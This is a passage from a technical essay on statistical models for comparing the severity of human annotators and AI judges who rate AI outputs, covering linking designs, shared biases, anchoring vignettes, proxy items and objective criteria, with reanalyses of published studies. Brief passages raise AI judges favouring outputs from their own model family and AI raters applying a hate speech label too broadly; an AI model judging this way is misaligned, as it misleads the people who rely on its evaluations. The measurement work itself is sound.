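Severities are comparable only if shared outputs connect the evaluators. Suppose annotators rate one batch of 500 outputs and AI judges rate a different batch. Raising the judges' severity and the quality of their batch by the same amount then leaves the probability of every rating unchanged, so each batch is measured on a scale with its own zero point.

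Not every pair of evaluators needs to share outputs. If X and Y rate some outputs together, and Y and Z rate others together, X and Z can be compared through Y. A researcher can check a design by drawing a dot for each evaluator and each output, and a line from evaluator to output for each rating. If every evaluator can be reached from every other by following the lines, they can all be placed on one scale.

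One shared output is enough in theory to compare two evaluators' severity, but the estimate is far too imprecise to be useful. With the thresholds used above, the standard error of the difference in severity is about 1.5/√n logits when two evaluators share n outputs of middling quality, or 0.15 for 100 outputs. If the comparison passes through five links of 100 outputs each, the standard error grows to 0.33. Outputs that both evaluators rate 1, or both rate 5, add no information about the difference, because their quality alone can explain the matching ratings.

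A small set of outputs that many evaluators rate can link the ratings in a large design. The hate speech corpus that Sachdeva and Boudol reanalysed contains 50,070 comments rated by 11,143 human annotators, so nobody could have rated more than a small part of it. Its original scale relied on 70 reference comments with more than 200 ratings each.

### What becomes testable

In the invented table, AI judges placed every threshold half a unit below the annotators'. If both populations rate the same outputs, we can estimate this difference, but we cannot tell from the ratings whether the annotators are too strict or the judges too generous.

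Estimating discrimination requires more evaluators per output. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier, two evaluators provide one correlation, which depends on the product of their loadings. Three evaluators provide three correlations, just enough to estimate three loadings. (The Rasch model avoids the issue by assuming that all evaluators have the same discrimination, as Kartáč and colleagues did.) Once the loadings are known, the analyst can place each evaluator's thresholds on the common quality scale and distinguish a population that avoids the end categories from one whose outputs vary less.

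It also becomes possible to test whether two populations respond to the same quality. Suppose two evaluators from each population rate every output, and evaluators within a population are interchangeable. Write r_11 for the correlation between two impressions from population 1, r_22 for two from population 2, and r_12 for one from each. If all of them reflect one latent quality, then

r_12 = √(r_11 × r_22)

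With r_11 = 0.49 and r_22 = 0.81, the correlation between populations should be 0.63 if both respond to the same quality. If it is only 0.40, the qualities they respond to correlate at about 0.40/0.63 ≈ 0.63. Perhaps one population rewards thoroughness and the other brevity. No shift of thresholds could produce this result, so it distinguishes a difference in what the populations consider helpful from a difference in how strictly they rate.

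### Severity that depends on the developer

A population may also be stricter with one developer than with another. Suppose each population's ratings, analysed on a common scale, put the developers' average outputs at these positions in logits:

| | Developer A | Developer B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Population 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 |

The two populations' estimates of A's lead differ by 0.6. If population 2 rated more severely overall, both figures in its row would fall by the same amount and its estimate would still be −0.1. If A's outputs were better than assumed, both figures in A's column would rise equally and the estimates would still differ by 0.6. The 0.6 is therefore identified, and it measures an interaction between population and developer.

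The ratings do not show which population is responsible. Each row below fits them equally well:

| True lead of A | Population 1's bias towards A | Population 2's bias towards A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 1.0 | −0.5 | −1.1 |

Population 1 may be fair while population 2 penalises A, or population 2 may be fair while population 1 favours A. These two readings rank the developers differently. Constraining the interactions to average zero gives the second row, with A ahead by 0.2. That constraint splits the disagreement evenly between the populations, but the ratings provide no evidence for an even split over any other.

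The populations are equally severe on B's outputs, but population 2 is more severe by 0.6 on A's, so any single figure for their relative severity depends on the mix of outputs. A study should therefore have both populations rate the same outputs from each developer. If they share only outputs from A, an analyst could use the 0.6 to correct population 2's ratings of B and introduce an error.

Sachdeva and Boudol estimated interactions of this type between nine AI raters and 14 groups of people the comments targeted. Of the 126 interactions, 82 were significant. The analysis fixed the comments' scores at values from human ratings, so a significant interaction shows that an AI rater and the human raters treated a group differently, but not whose ratings were biased.

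### A bias that everyone shares

Now suppose every evaluator favours one developer by the same amount. Let output i come from developer d, and let h_d be the bonus that all evaluators give to that developer's outputs, in units of latent quality. The model becomes

ln[P(k)/P(k − 1)] = (q_i + h_d) − c_r − t_k

Define a new quality for each output, q_i* = q_i + h_d. Substituting it gives

ln[P(k)/P(k − 1)] = q_i* − c_r − t_k

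This is the ordinary model without bias. Every rating by every evaluator has the same probability in both versions, so every possible data set does too. No statistical test can tell the versions apart, however many evaluators or outputs there are. For example, A's outputs could have quality 0.5 with no favouritism, or quality 0.2 with a shared bonus of 0.3.

The proof extends beyond the Rasch model. If evaluators have different discriminations a_r and thresholds b_rk, quality enters through a_r(q_i + h_d − b_rk), and the same substitution works. The shared bias can also depend on something other than the developer. If every evaluator adds w points of perceived quality per hundred words, q_i* absorbs each output's length effect. The latent variable consists of whatever the evaluators' impressions have in common, and only departures from that common part can appear as severity or as an interaction.

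AI judges are especially likely to share biases. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) note in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* that these judges may have overlapping training data, similar training on human preferences and the same stylistic habits, so they may agree for the same wrong reason. The latent variable in their model represents the panel's consensus, which they distinguish from the correct answer.

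In one test by Ba and colleagues, panels of 17 judges chose between two answers to multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, where the right answer is known. The majority was wrong on 23% of the questions. Disagreement among the judges would warn of some of these errors. But Ba and colleagues also ranked the verdicts by risk, using the panel's overall uncertainty and any mismatch between a judge's confidence and the other judges' answers, and 6% of the verdicts in the half ranked safest were still wrong. Helpfulness ratings usually have no answer key that would reveal such errors.

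### More evaluators or more questions

The many-facet model assumes local independence, which means that among outputs of the same quality, one evaluator's rating does not help predict another's. Two evaluators who both like long answers violate this assumption, because a high rating from one suggests that the output is long, and so predicts a high rating from the other.

The consequence is easiest to see with impressions instead of ratings. Let each impression be

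q + e + noise

where e is an error that all evaluators make about this particular output, and the noise differs between evaluators. Suppose quality has a variance of 1, the shared error 0.5 and the noise 1. Averaging over R evaluators reduces the variance of the noise to 1/R but leaves the shared error at 0.5. A model that assumes independence counts that error as part of quality:

| Evaluators per output | Reliability according to the model | Share of variance that is really quality |
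|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.66 |

As evaluators are added, the reported reliability approaches 1, but the share of variation due to quality cannot exceed 0.67. With 100 evaluators, the estimates would be extremely stable, but a third of their variation would still be unrelated to quality.

Richard Patz, Brian Junker and colleagues addressed a related problem in 2002 with the hierarchical rater model, developed for exams where several markers grade the same answer. The many-facet model treats each additional rating as new evidence about the candidate's ability. But if ten people mark one essay, they provide much more evidence about the essay than about the candidate's ability to write other essays.

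Their model therefore has two stages. In the first, the candidate's ability determines, with some randomness, an ideal rating ξ for the answer. In the second, each marker reports that ideal rating with some bias and inconsistency:

P(rating = k, given ξ) is proportional to exp(−(k − ξ − φ)²/(2ψ²))

Here φ is the marker's bias, which is negative for a severe marker, and ψ measures inconsistency. If the ideal rating is 4, a marker with φ = −0.5 and ψ = 0.5 gives a 3 about 49% of the time, a 4 just as often, and other ratings rarely.

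For AI outputs, the first stage connects latent helpfulness to the ideal answer to "How helpful is this response?" The second connects that ideal answer to what each evaluator reports. Additional evaluators provide information only about the second stage. With enough of them, the ideal answer for each output becomes practically certain, but there is still only one ideal answer per output.

Suppose latent helpfulness has a standard deviation of 1, the first stage adds randomness with a standard deviation of 0.9, and an ideal rating of 4 covers impressions between 0.5 and 1.5. Even if unlimited evaluators establish that an output's ideal rating is 4, the output's helpfulness still has a standard deviation of about 0.69. In practice, the 0.9 would also be unknown. One ideal rating per output provides no more information about the first stage than one ordinary rating per output did, so the discrimination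 of the question itself is again unidentified.

For example, a response may look complete and confident but contain instructions that fail when the user tries them. Fifty evaluators who only read it may agree on a 5. Their agreement shows how people who have read the response judge it on this question. To find out how well that judgment tracks helpfulness in the fuller sense, researchers would need a second item, such as whether the instructions worked.

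### Four versions of one AI judge

Choi and colleagues get their four indicators from one AI judge by making small changes to its prompt, such as typos. In their graded response model, each version of the prompt has its own discrimination and thresholds, but each output has a single latent quality shared across all four versions. They tested seven AI judges from 2024 and 2025 on several datasets, including HelpSteer2.

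They first ask whether a judge is consistent, using two measures. Marginal reliability, ρ, is the share of the variance in estimated quality that does not come from uncertainty in the estimates, and they require at least 0.70. The second measure, C_V, compares the four prompts. For each prompt, they calculate how much estimated quality varies among outputs with the same rating. C_V is the standard deviation of the four results divided by their mean, and it should be at most 0.10.

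They then compare each judge with human ratings. The breadth ratio takes the gap in median latent quality between outputs with the highest and the lowest rating, and divides the judge's gap by the human one. The distance is the average amount by which one would have to move the judge's latent qualities to reproduce the human distribution. For helpfulness, the results were:

| Judge | C_V | ρ | Breadth ratio | Distance |
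|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.03 | 0.86 | 1.80 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.84 | 1.83 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.30 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.27 | 0.72 | 1.61 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.37 | 0.78 | 1.58 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.13 | 0.64 | 1.86 | 0.30 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.28 | 0.66 | 1.65 | 0.31 |

Only Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o met both standards of consistency. This part of the method is useful because a judge whose ratings change with a few typos is a poor instrument. But C_V measures only whether the prompts sort outputs with equal precision, so four equally imprecise prompts would still get a perfect score of 0.

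Choi and colleagues make the larger claim that latent quality belongs to the output and not to the judge, which would make it comparable across judges. They call it "the common scale" in slides for the machine learning conference ICML. They argue that four prompts jointly determine the quality of each output, so the estimate does not reflect the quirks of any one prompt.

That argument works for the quirks of a prompt but not for those of the judge, because all four versions use the same judge. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not explicitly capture a judge's preference for its own outputs or for longer ones, and suggest DIF methods as future work.

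Their own figures suggest the judge-specific part is large. McDonald's ω, which here measures consistency across the four prompts, was between 0.91 and 0.98 for helpfulness, yet the judges' ratings correlated with human ratings at only 0.29 to 0.49. Noise in the human ratings lowers those correlations but cannot fully explain them, because the same human ratings would need a different reliability for each judge. Allowing for each judge's own inconsistency, they would need a reliability of about 0.27 to account for GPT-4o's correlation of 0.49, and about 0.12 to account for Llama 4 Maverick's 0.29.

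Leniency raises a separate difficulty. Choi and colleagues imply, but do not state, that they fit each judge separately. They explain that a judge that gives only 3s, 4s and 5s yields two thresholds, while one that uses the whole scale yields four. They also fix the scale with a standard normal prior, which sets the expected average quality to 0. If each judge has its own fit, the mean is close to 0 however lenient the judge is.

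If two judges rate the same 1,000 outputs and one places every threshold half a unit lower, that judge's fit will have lower thresholds but the same average quality. The prior on the thresholds, also centred on 0, pulls slightly the other way, but with only 16 thresholds against 1,000 outputs, the mean quality would move by less than 0.02 even if the thresholds averaged −1. Choi and colleagues read a large distance with a breadth ratio near 1 as a sign that a judge is systematically lenient or strict. With separate fits, however, leniency alone would leave the distance near 0, and a large distance would have to come from the shape or spread of the distributions.

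The breadth ratios are also hard to interpret, because Choi and colleagues do not describe how they fitted the model to the human ratings. If they used one human rating per output, the model would pull the estimated qualities strongly towards the average. With a discrimination of 1, the middle of the prior, the estimates would have roughly half the standard deviation of true quality. Four nearly identical ratings from an AI judge would shrink the estimates much less. The ratio could then come close to 2 even if people and the judge perceived quality in the same way, and the reported ratios for helpfulness run from 1.58 to 1.86. Choi and colleagues also mention that this phase relies only on the original prompt, so it may have used a single rating per output from both people and the judge. In that case neither discrimination is identified, and the ratio depends heavily on the priors.

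The same ratings could support a better comparison. All seven judges rated the same outputs, so a single model could estimate one quality value for each output and separate thresholds for each judge, which would capture differences in leniency. The model would also need an error term for each combination of judge and output, because one judge's ratings under four prompts are not equivalent to ratings from four independent evaluators. With that term, mistakes that a judge repeats across prompts would affect an output's estimated quality only to the extent that other judges made them too.

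## Anchor outputs and other outside information

When two developers use different evaluators, each group seldom rates the other developer's outputs, so the ratings alone cannot separate the evaluators' severity from the outputs' quality. One remedy is for both groups to rate the same small, fixed set of outputs as well as their usual ones. Survey researchers use a version of this method because people who rate their own health or happiness are each rating something different.

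### Anchoring vignettes

King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The five answer options ranged from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". The Chinese respondents reported having more say than the Mexican respondents, although Mexican voters had recently removed their ruling party in a free election and nothing similar had happened in China.

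The respondents also answered the same question about five invented people who lacked clean drinking water, presented in short descriptions called anchoring vignettes. One of them, Alison, supports an opposition candidate who has promised to act and is about to win. Another, Moses, cannot vote, thinks nobody in government cares, and suffers in silence. Moses has the same amount of say no matter who reads about him, so if one country's respondents rate his say higher than another's do, they must have a lower standard for that rating. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below that of Moses.

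The statistical model is an ordered probit in which each group g has its own thresholds t_gk. In a simplified form, it is

P(own rating at most k) = Φ(t_gk − m_g)

P(rating of vignette j at most k) = Φ((t_gk − u_j)/σ)

Here m_g is the group's mean level, u_j is the level that vignette j describes, and σ is the noise in people's impressions of the vignettes. Each threshold equals the one below it plus exp(c_gk), which is always positive, so the thresholds stay in order. King and colleagues also let the mean and the thresholds depend on age, sex and education.

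The first equation alone cannot separate m_g from the thresholds, but adding the second makes this possible, in principle with a single vignette. Raising one group's thresholds would change its predicted ratings of the vignettes, and u_j cannot rise to compensate because that would also change the other groups' predicted ratings.

This argument needs two assumptions. Response consistency means that people use the same thresholds to rate the vignettes as to rate themselves, so t_gk appears in both equations. Vignette equivalence means that all groups perceive a given vignette as describing the same level, apart from random error, so u_j has no subscript g.

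In an ordinary ordered probit, China scored 0.67 higher than Mexico, but when the vignettes were included, Mexico scored 0.36 higher. The threshold between "no say" and "little say" was about 1.06 lower in China, so Chinese respondents needed much less influence before they reported having any.

King and colleagues could check the method more directly on eyesight, because some respondents in China and Slovakia also took an eye test. The ordinary analysis of self-reports showed almost no difference between the countries (0.01). The analysis using vignettes showed that Chinese eyesight was 0.46 worse, and the eye test also showed it was worse. This agreement is encouraging, but it comes from one comparison between two countries.

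### Tests of the two assumptions

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research*, Grol-Prokopczyk, Verdes-Tennant and colleagues (2015) tested the assumptions on a much larger scale. They used World Health Organization surveys of 52,388 people in ten countries, which included five vignettes for each of eight aspects of health, such as pain, sleep and memory. About a quarter of the respondents rated each set. They also analysed a survey of 4,528 Americans that included three vignettes for each of five aspects.

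Their weaker test of vignette equivalence was whether people ranked the vignettes in the intended order. Even with ties counted as correct, only 44% of people in the ten countries did so for sleep, and 70% for mobility, the best result. The American figures were between 71% and 91%, but the Americans had three vignettes to rank instead of five, which is easier.

Teresa Bago d'Uva and colleagues proposed the stronger test in 2011. It compares the distance between any two vignettes across groups, which should be the same if all groups perceive the vignettes alike. Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues fixed the position of one vignette and compared two models, one in which each of the other vignettes had the same position in every group and one in which their positions could depend on country, age, sex and education. The researchers rejected equivalence for all 13 sets of vignettes. For pain in the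 ten countries, the likelihood-ratio statistic was 4,274 on 72 degrees of freedom.

These differences were not trivial ones that reached significance only because the samples were large. Among men under 50 with primary schooling, the distance between the mildest and the worst pain vignette was about 1.3 standard deviations in Mexico and 4.5 in Russia. Part of this gap may come from how respondents understood the answer options rather than the vignettes. The most severe option was "Extreme/Cannot do", and Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues suspect that some Mexicans took it to mean that they could not answer the question. Only 14% of Mexicans chose it for the worst pain vignette, compared with 49% of respondents elsewhere. But large differences between countries appeared for every aspect of health, and some vignettes mentioned computer work or reading newspapers, which are much more common in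 some countries than in others.

Even the stronger test can't detect a shift in perception that is the same for every vignette. If Mexicans perceived every pain vignette as half a unit milder than Russians did, all the distances would match and the test would pass, but the correction would be wrong by half a unit. A failed test also doesn't show which vignettes are at fault, because the choice of the fixed vignette is arbitrary. The same problem arises with items, where the data identify only relative DIF.

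Response consistency had stronger support. For eyesight and mobility, Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues estimated thresholds once from the vignettes and once from people's self-ratings combined with eye tests or timed walks. The spacing of the thresholds was similar overall in the two sets, although it clearly differed for eyesight in Russia. The comparison could not show whether one whole set was higher than the other.

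Correcting people's ratings of their own eyesight with the vignettes did not improve the ranking of the six countries. The ratings put China first, Mexico second and Ghana fifth both before and after the correction, while an eye test put Ghana first and Mexico last. Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues provisionally advise against correcting ratings with vignettes that clearly fail the tests. Someone who knows the languages and cultures can often guess the direction of bias in the original answers, but guessing it after a faulty correction is much harder. *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes* later found that adding pictures seemed to improve response consistency, but equivalence remained difficult.

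### Anchor outputs

For AI ratings, anchor outputs serve as the vignettes. They are a fixed set of responses that every evaluator population rates with the usual question. The mathematics is the same as for linking evaluators through shared outputs. The practical difference is that a developer can keep the same anchors for years and ask each new population to rate them.

In the invented example from the start, the annotators' thresholds are −2, −1, 0 and 1, the judges' are half a unit lower, and the discrimination is 2. Suppose developer A has only the annotators' ratings of its own outputs and developer B has only the judges' ratings of its own. Both averages are 3.95, so the developers look level. Both populations then rate three kinds of anchor:

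| Quality of anchor | Annotators, at least 4 | Judges, at least 4 | Annotators, mean | Judges, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 12% | 27% | 2.52 | 3.00 |
| 0 | 50% | 73% | 3.48 | 3.95 |
| 1 | 88% | 95% | 4.36 | 4.68 |

For every anchor, the judges' odds of giving at least a 4 are 2.7 times the annotators' odds, a difference of 1 in log-odds. One unit on the threshold scale corresponds to 2 in log-odds, because the annotators' thresholds for 3 and 4 are one unit apart and, for any given anchor, their log-odds of giving at least a 3 are 2 higher than their log-odds of giving at least a 4. The judges' thresholds are therefore 0.5 units lower than the annotators'.

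Once the judges' thresholds are corrected, their average rating of 3.95 for B corresponds to a quality of 0. The annotators would have given outputs of that quality an average of 3.48, so A is ahead. If the judges had also rated A's outputs, their average of 4.36 would correspond to the annotators' 3.95, so the correction would also remove the gap of 0.41 between the populations.

Correcting the thresholds is safer than subtracting a constant from the means, because the judges' means exceed the annotators' by 0.48 for the weakest anchor but only 0.32 for the strongest.

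If each population supplies 400 ratings of middling anchors, the percentages rated 4 or higher are enough to estimate the shift with a standard error of about 0.08. The ratings should come from many evaluators, since 400 ratings from two annotators would mostly reflect how those two people rate.

An anchor output with a quality of 3 would get a 5 from either population at least 98% of the time, so it would reveal almost nothing about their thresholds. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide to the survey method, recommends spacing the vignettes evenly over the range of ordinary answers. It also recommends presenting them in random order, because people who see them in order may just put one in each category.

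At least two anchors of different quality are necessary if one population is less consistent than the other. With a single anchor, thresholds that are far apart look the same as ratings with little noise. The distance between two anchors is the same for both populations, so it can serve as a common unit. King and colleagues illustrate this with ratings that are continuous and free of noise. If y is a person's own rating and z_1 and z_2 are the same person's ratings of two vignettes, then

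true level = (y − z_1)/(z_2 − z_1)

The lower vignette supplies the zero and the distance between the vignettes supplies the unit.

### When anchors mislead

Response consistency is more plausible for AI outputs than for health. People may judge their own health and a stranger's by different standards, and someone out of work may have a financial reason to understate their own health. An annotator who rates two chatbot responses has no such stake in either. The organisers can also mix unlabelled anchors into an ordinary batch, so that annotators do not know which outputs are anchors.

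The assumption can still fail if annotators recognise an anchor they have seen many times, or if an AI judge's training data includes the anchors and their usual ratings. It can also fail when a judge rates outputs from its own model family, because the judge is then more like a person rating their own health. If it favours those outputs, anchors from other models will not show which thresholds it uses for its own family's outputs.

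Equivalence is the greater worry, because an output can actually be more helpful to one population than to another. An explanation full of technical terms may help engineers and confuse beginners. A joke about an ethnic group may do more harm to members of that group than to other readers. Suppose engineers and beginners have identical thresholds, but the anchors are 0.5 more helpful to engineers. The analyst would conclude that engineers are lenient by 0.5 and would lower the estimated quality of everything they rated. For outputs that help both groups equally, this correction would create an error of 0.5.

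King and colleagues had a similar problem when they considered describing a healthy person as someone who can run 20 kilometres. To some people in sub-Saharan Africa, wanting to run such a distance was a sign of oddness or even of mental illness, so they judged this person less healthy than someone who could manage only five kilometres.

*Anchoring Vignettes* gives a simple formula for the error that remains. Let D_o be the evaluators' bias on ordinary outputs and D_a their bias on the anchors. The ordinary ratings contain quality plus D_o, and the correction subtracts D_a, which leaves

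quality + (D_o − D_a)

The correction therefore helps only if D_a has the same sign as D_o and is less than twice as large as D_o. *Anchoring Vignettes* says this should normally be true, because the same person rates both the anchors and the other outputs. That is reasonable if the bias is general leniency, but less reasonable if the bias depends on an output's style.

Suppose developer A's outputs have a true quality of 0.5, developer B's have a true quality of 0, and all the anchors come from A. If the judges are lenient by 0.5 towards everything and by a further 0.3 towards B's bulleted lists, the anchors reveal only the 0.5. After the correction, B's estimated quality is 0.3 instead of 0, and A's estimated lead is 0.2 instead of 0.5. If the judges are instead lenient by 0.5 towards A's style and not at all towards B's, the corrected estimates put B at −0.5 and A's lead at 1.0, twice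 its true size. The uncorrected thresholds would have given the right estimate for B.

The remedy is to include anchors from every developer and estimate the shift separately for each developer. This puts the judges' ratings on the annotators' scale even if the judges treat the developers differently. Any favouritism the annotators show toward particular developers would remain, since their ratings define the scale.

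### Repeated ratings

If the same evaluators rate the same outputs twice, the noise changes between occasions but the quality does not. The correlation between the two impressions therefore equals the share of their variance that is not noise, called the reliability. A statistician can estimate the reliability from a table of paired ratings by assuming the impressions follow bell curves.

Collecting repeated ratings of the same outputs identifies the noise variance and therefore the discrimination, neither of which can be determined from one rating per output. For the earlier group whose impressions had a standard deviation of 1.3, a discrimination of 2 implies a correlation of 0.85 between repeated ratings, while a discrimination of 1.03 implies 0.44. A modest number of repeats would therefore be enough to distinguish the two.

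Repeated ratings contain no information about severity, because a severe evaluator is severe both times. Using them also assumes that errors are independent between occasions. An annotator who remembers the first rating will probably repeat it, and an AI judge whose settings remove randomness will give the same rating every time, whether or not that rating is good. An evaluator's lasting preferences, such as a taste for long answers, count as quality.

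The thing being measured may also change between ratings. *Should researchers use single indicators, best indicators, or multiple indicators* (Hayduk and Littvay, 2012) describes an experiment in which people stopped someone who was walking towards them as soon as the distance became uncomfortable. Each person did this ten times under the same conditions. A model with one constant preference per person did not fit the data, but a model in which each preference carried over to the next occasion with some changes did. An annotator's idea of helpfulness might likewise change during a long session, and the noise estimate would then include that change.

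### An assumed reliability

Without repeated ratings, an analyst can assume a value for the noise by setting the loading to 1 and the noise variance to a chosen share of the rating's total variance. Hayduk and Littvay recommend this for models with a single indicator. They used 3% for the distances in the experiment and between 5% and 10% for questions in a survey of Catholic seminarians. Ratings of helpfulness probably need a much higher percentage.

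To see how much the results depend on the choice, Hayduk and Littvay suggest repeating the analysis with half and double the chosen value. For the group with a standard deviation of 1.3, the results are:

| Assumed share of noise | Discrimination | Variance of quality |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 2.18 | 1.48 |
| 25% | 1.54 | 1.27 |
| 50% | 1.09 | 0.85 |

All three rows fit a single rating per output equally well. Hayduk and Littvay point out that if the data cannot identify the noise variance, a wrong value will not worsen the fit or trigger a warning. Assuming the same reliability in two groups also affects the comparison. If the other group has a standard deviation of 1, the assumption forces its discrimination to be 1.3 times as high, whatever the evaluators did.

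The share of rating variance to treat as noise also depends on what the latent variable represents. If it is how helpful a response looks to a careful reader, only slips and momentary impressions are noise. If it is how much the response helps the user, the reader's failure to notice a wrong instruction is also noise, and the share should be larger. An assumed reliability is most useful for estimating how strongly quality correlates with something else, such as response length, because noise weakens the observed correlation. It does not help separate severity from average quality.

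### Proxy items

A proxy item is another recorded variable that depends on the quality being rated, such as whether users pressed a thumbs-up button or had to ask again. As with three evaluators, a rating and two proxies give enough correlations to estimate the rating's discrimination in each group. This assumes local independence, which fails if longer answers attract both higher ratings and more thumbs-up than shorter answers of the same quality.

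Identifying a difference in thresholds requires an anchor item, a proxy that works identically in every group. This assumption may be hard to defend. For example, if A's app shows the thumbs-up button under every response and B's app hides it in a menu, equally good responses will get different numbers of thumbs-up.

Questions that seem close in meaning can differ in how comparable their answers are across groups. *Single-item measures of happiness and life satisfaction* (Raudenská, 2023) found that the loadings and intercepts of a happiness question varied less between countries than those of a life satisfaction question. But in each round of the surveys, the parameters differed in several countries, so only a few countries had comparable average scores. A question about satisfaction with a response might therefore be a poor anchor for one about helpfulness.

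### Response times

People tend to decide faster when the answer is clear, so someone who is very happy will probably say so sooner than someone who is only just happy. In *Happy Times*, Liu and Netzer (2023) use response times to learn how a latent trait is distributed among people who gave the same answer. Bond and Lang's reversals of rankings depend on that distribution.

Liu and Netzer tested the idea in an online survey of about 8,000 people. After each main question, a second question asked people to refine their answer, for example by choosing between "very happy" and "moderately happy". Those who chose the more extreme option had answered the main question faster on average. This was true in all 28 comparisons, 25 of which were significant at the 1% level.

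Response time falls as the latent trait moves further above the highest threshold in the top category, or further below the lowest threshold in the bottom category. Response times in the middle categories are uninformative, because moving away from one threshold means moving towards another. Two groups can be compared on a yes-or-no question without assuming a bell curve. Group A is ahead of group B at every level of the trait if, for every time limit, A has at least as many "yes" answers within that limit and no more "no" answers.

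In the earlier example, B's outputs had a lower mean than A's (0 against 0.5) but a larger standard deviation (1.3 against 1), so stretching the top of the scale could put B ahead. If noise is small, response times could show whether B has more of the very best outputs. About 1.05% of B's outputs lie above 3, compared with 0.62% of A's, so B would receive more of the fastest 5s. If A received more, that would be evidence against the reversal.

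These results assume that everyone has the same thresholds and the same relationship between response time and distance from a threshold. Liu and Netzer relax the second assumption in several ways, but severity remains a problem because response times depend only on the distance between the trait and the thresholds. Raising both by the same amount changes neither the answers nor the times.

In the three-option version of the survey, the middle category prevented Liu and Netzer from establishing any difference between groups without assuming a distribution. They therefore suggest that two answer options may be better than several if response times are available. Bond and Lang's test of shared thresholds needs at least four options, so an evaluator who wants to use both methods would have to ask two questions.

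Reading time is a further difficulty with AI outputs. Liu and Netzer adjusted for slow respondents by comparing each person's times with the time that person took to state their marital status. This would not adjust for differences in output length. If B's responses are longer, annotators will take longer to rate them even when the decision is easy. AI judges' response times depend largely on the length of the text and the load on the hardware, so there is little reason to expect the same pattern.

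### Objective criteria

Some outputs have a result that does not depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether a program passes its tests or a proof is valid. If success depends on quality in the same way for every developer, the result can serve as an anchor for identifying real differences in average quality between them.

Suppose 69% of A's programs pass their tests and 50% of B's do. If quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 for both developers, and programs from both need the same quality to pass, A's mean quality is 0.5 higher. If the ratings, analysed with common thresholds, put A ahead by 0.8, then evaluators are favouring A by 0.3.

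Comparing ratings only among the programs that passed would be a mistake. If a program passes whenever its quality is above 0, the passing programs' average quality is 1.01 for A and 0.80 for B, so even unbiased evaluators should still give A's programs higher ratings.

An objective criterion can also settle questions that additional evaluators cannot. When one population put A ahead by 0.5 and another put B ahead by 0.1, the ratings did not show which population was biased. If a trustworthy criterion put A ahead by 0.5, that would suggest the second population was biased. A criterion could also expose a bias that all evaluators share, provided the criterion does not share it. But it would not show how good an output must be to deserve a 4, because passing a test does not inherently correspond to any particular helpfulness rating.

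The criterion also has to measure what evaluators are asked to rate. Code can pass every test and still be hard to read or maintain. If B's code is clearer, evaluators may rightly rate it higher than its pass rate suggests. Pass rates may also be unfair to one developer, for instance if the tests appeared in the other model's training data.

Objective measurement is often expensive, but it need not cover every output. Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues suggest collecting objective measures for some survey respondents and using them to adjust everyone's ratings. An evaluator could similarly test a random sample of each developer's outputs, estimate how ratings relate to success for that developer, and use that estimate to adjust the ratings of the other outputs. The sample has to be random within each kind of task. If the evaluator tests only coding tasks, the adjustment may not be valid for advice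 or creative writing, where a developer's style may affect the ratings differently.

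## What differs between evaluator populations

With shared outputs and anchors, researchers can measure how far apart two evaluator populations are. But a single figure for relative severity can combine several kinds of difference, which are easier to tell apart when evaluators answer more than one question about the same material.

### AI models and people on one scale

Sachdeva and Boudol compared how nine AI models and human raters answered ten questions about hate speech in social media comments. People wrote the comments, so the study shows how evaluators behave but not how they rate AI outputs. Some questions are mild, such as whether a comment is negative, disrespectful or insulting. Others ask whether it dehumanises a group, calls for violence against it, or calls for mass killing. The first nine questions have five answer options each. The tenth asks for an overall verdict on whether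 the comment contains hate speech (yes, no or unclear).

Sachdeva and Boudol estimated the severity of nine language models from the corpus's 70 reference comments, using a many-facet Rasch model with the comments and questions fixed at values from human ratings. All nine had lower severity than the median human. Higher ratings mean more hatred, so a model with low severity flags comments readily, which many people would call strict. The estimates ran from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. At a severity of −1.27, the odds of choosing the next more hateful answer are about 3.6 times the odds at a severity of 0. In a larger set of 33 models, more capable ones tended to flag less readily (a correlation of 0.52 between severity and a general capability index).

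When Sachdeva and Boudol let each model's severity vary by question, it differed significantly from the model's general severity in 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question. All nine models applied the overall hate speech label more readily than their general severity predicted. They were mostly more reluctant than predicted to say that a comment dehumanised people, called for violence or called for genocide.

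Two comments illustrate the second tendency. In one, the writer swore at an immigrant and told them to learn the language. About 65% of people called it dehumanising, compared with 22% of the models. The other described violence against disabled people. About 88% of people and the same share of models agreed that it was violent, but 75% of people and only 11% of models also called it genocidal. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models read the severe questions literally but call almost anything hate speech if negative language appears near the name of a targeted group. They suspect that safety training makes the models apply that label so broadly, but they did not test this.

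### What the overall question would have hidden

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model has a general severity of −0.5, and that its severity is 0.7 lower on the hate speech label (−1.2) and 0.8 higher on genocide (0.3). An evaluator who collected only the hate speech label would estimate −1.2 and conclude that the model overrates every kind of hatred. Raising the model's ratings threshold by 1.2 would correct the label, but the data would not show that the model already under-detected calls for genocide.

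The models shared a reading of "hate speech" that differed from the human one, and their agreement with each other would not have revealed this. On the overall question, their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.861, the second highest of the ten questions, but their average agreement with the median human answer was the lowest of the ten, with a weighted kappa of 0.700 (where 1 is perfect agreement).

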